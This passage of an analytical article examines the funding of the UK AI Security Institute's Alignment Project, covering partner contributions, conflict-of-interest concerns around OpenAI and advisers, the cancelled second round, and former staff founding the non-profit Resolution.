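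OpenAI's grant, Canada's contribution and the full Amazon credits add up to about £11.2 million, or 41% of the £27 million total if the credits are part of it. UK AISI hasn't made clear whether they are. In February it wrote that the funding supports "the people, time, compute and collaboration" that researchers need, which suggests the credits are included. But OpenAI described grants of £50,000 to £1 million with access to computing as an optional extra, and AISI also lists computing separately from funding on the project's website. The website now says that AISI awarded over £27 million in the first round, and it would be odd to count £5 million of credits as awarded when that was only the most Amazon would give.

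The £27 million total therefore probably excludes the credits, though the evidence is thin. Without them, only about £6.2 million, or 23%, comes from a partner that has published an amount. More than half of the total is untraceable whether or not the credits are included.

Public statements differ on whether £27 million is a minimum or a maximum. The UK government announced "over" £27 million in February, but Narayan told Parliament two weeks later that the consortium was distributing "up to £27m", according to Parallel Parliament.

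### The dispute over industry money

City AM wrote at the launch that the project's "heavy reliance on corporate partners" raised questions about its independence. Those questions became harder to dismiss in February, because OpenAI and Anthropic now both support research into the risks of products they sell, through an institute that also tests their models before release. Testers might be less strict with a company's models if they want its money, and researchers hoping for another grant might avoid work that would embarrass the company paying for it.

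OpenAI's £5.6 million grant is probably a small part of the legitimate worry about testing, because the money is for outside researchers and UK AISI has much larger sums from the government. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an additional £120 million for the institute in October 2026.

UK AISI depends on the companies far more for access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on goodwill. They add that, according to Politico, the White House asked the leading AI companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. A company could also delay a model to punish the institute, whether or not it had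 ever given money to the Alignment Project.

OpenAI addressed the worry about research by writing that its funding doesn't create a new selection process, "nor influence the existing process". But the existing process allowed funders to score applications by their own criteria, so OpenAI could have picked its favourites from the shortlist without changing the process.

The timing supports OpenAI, however. UK AISI had designed the programme and published its research priorities about seven months before OpenAI joined, and it had planned to send out decisions in November 2025. OpenAI described the proposals as already vetted when it announced its grant in February, so it probably had little or no say over which ones passed the expert review. It may still have had a say over which of the successful proposals its own money would support. UK AISI could settle that question by publishing the funder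 of each project.

A company can benefit from a research agenda that it didn't choose. OpenAI listed complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography among the subjects the fund supports. Theorems in these fields may turn out to be very important for safety, but they are unlikely to create bad publicity for ChatGPT soon, so a sceptic could call the fund a comfortable choice for an AI company. But the lack of immediate effect on products also makes these subjects hard to fund elsewhere, since companies have less commercial reason to do the research themselves. If AI companies gave nothing, the public and charities would bear the whole cost of studying risks that the companies create. Giving through a government institute at least puts expert reviewers between the company and the researchers.

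Two of the fund's advisers have ties that complicate this defence. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board. He was already advising the Alignment Project at its launch, so his appointment didn't result from OpenAI's grant, but the fund now takes advice from a director of one of its largest known donors. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, which won one of the first 60 grants.

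How much these ties matter depends on what the advisers do. The UK government wrote in February that the advisory board "led" the project, though the Selection Board makes the funding decisions. An adviser who helps set the priorities can still make some proposals more likely to succeed. In its announcement of the awards, the institute named Bengio as LawZero's founder but didn't explain how it had handled his two roles or say whether he took part in the decision.

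Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, objected on different grounds. He told Capacity (*OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project*, 2026) that Britain's AI innovation shouldn't depend too heavily on "foreign-owned tech giants" and that safety also depends on where data is stored and who owns the infrastructure. Civo competes with Amazon and Microsoft, so Boost has a commercial interest in this argument. The argument also applies only weakly to the Alignment Project, because British researchers can use a proof or a published experiment regardless of who owned the computers.

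### Is £27 million a small sum?

In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn called £27 million "a rounding error" next to the trillions going into AI development, and asked how seriously the companies and the government were taking the project. He noted that OpenAI was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion. OpenAI's grant was less than a thousandth of 1% of that valuation. If OpenAI really thinks its own methods might fail, the grant is a very cheap way to insure against that.

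The comparison with AI development is a poor guide to what the money can achieve, because most AI development spending goes on chips and data centres, while theoretical research mainly needs people. At an assumed full cost of £90,000 per researcher per year, an average award of £450,000 would pay for one researcher for five years, or five researchers for one year.

Companies have since promised much larger contributions than the £27 million total, including for AI safety research. In October 2026, Nvidia promised $250 million of computing power for AI safety research in Britain over five years. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) lists Imperial College London and a research lab that Imperial founded with Oxford and UCL among the beneficiaries, but not the Alignment Project. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security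 Programs* (2026), OpenAI would give £100 million in computing and model credits to a planned government biosecurity lab, and Anthropic would give up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support.

OpenAI's pledge to the biosecurity lab is about 18 times its grant to the Alignment Project. But credits for its own models probably cost OpenAI much less than their stated value, and they can't pay a theorist's salary. For the kind of research OpenAI said it wanted from outsiders, £5.6 million in cash could be more useful than a much larger amount of computing.

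### The second round that didn't open in the summer

In February, the UK government and AISI both said a second round would open in the summer. By August, AISI had closed applications and written on the project's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It expected to run other academic grant programmes and directed researchers to its general grants page. It gave no reason for the change.

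AISI also wrote there that the first round alone had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. That was the full total it had announced, so a second round would have needed new money.

UK AISI did receive £120 million in new government money in the autumn. According to EconoTimes, the money is for testing AI systems, research and technical standards. Research could include grants to outsiders, but neither EconoTimes nor Hürriyet Daily News connected the money with the Alignment Project.

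In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued that the institute should avoid overstretching its technical staff and concentrate on work where it adds something unique, "rather than, for example, becoming a research funder". The institute had already been one for some time. Their concern about overstretching staff is fair, given how much staff time the Alignment Project needs. But OpenAI gave the institute's expert review and existing grant-making process as reasons for trusting it with the money. A funder with no technical staff of its own might have found it harder to attract partners.

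### Geoffrey Irving and Resolution

Several people who ran the fund have since started Resolution, a non-profit for alignment research based mainly in Berkeley, California. It launched as Sequent. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from UK AISI, and researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. In their launch post, the founders described the Alignment Project as a £30 million fund, which may be £27 million rounded up.

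Irving has left UK AISI. The launch post still gave his job as the institute's chief scientist, but in August 2026 he told a conference that he was "now the chief scientist at Resolution" and listed the institute among his former employers (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). UK AISI still has an alignment team. In October it was advertising for someone to lead one of the team's areas of work, and separately inviting interest in a research director role. The founders didn't mention the second round in their launch post, and AISI didn't mention their departure in its notice to applicants.

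Resolution has far more money than the fund its founders used to run. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, is its only funder so far and confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. The full $160 million is worth about £119 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's total, and the base alone is about three times that total.

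The Alignment Project spread its grants over separate teams, many of them in universities, while Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to use AI systems to automate much of their research. Its founders argue that ideas from different fields will combine faster when researchers work closely together, and that AI may advance too quickly for separate groups to compare notes every six months. They chose not to join an AI company partly because they might find that alignment is very hard, in which case "it is easier to be loud from the outside".

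This approach could leave some researchers worse off. The founders admitted that Resolution may compete with other groups for experienced people, and that it doesn't currently plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring. An economist or physicist new to alignment could get that mentoring from a research sponsor at the Alignment Project. Resolution plans to pass on a small part of its base grant to alignment researchers elsewhere, but it hasn't said how much or how they could apply.
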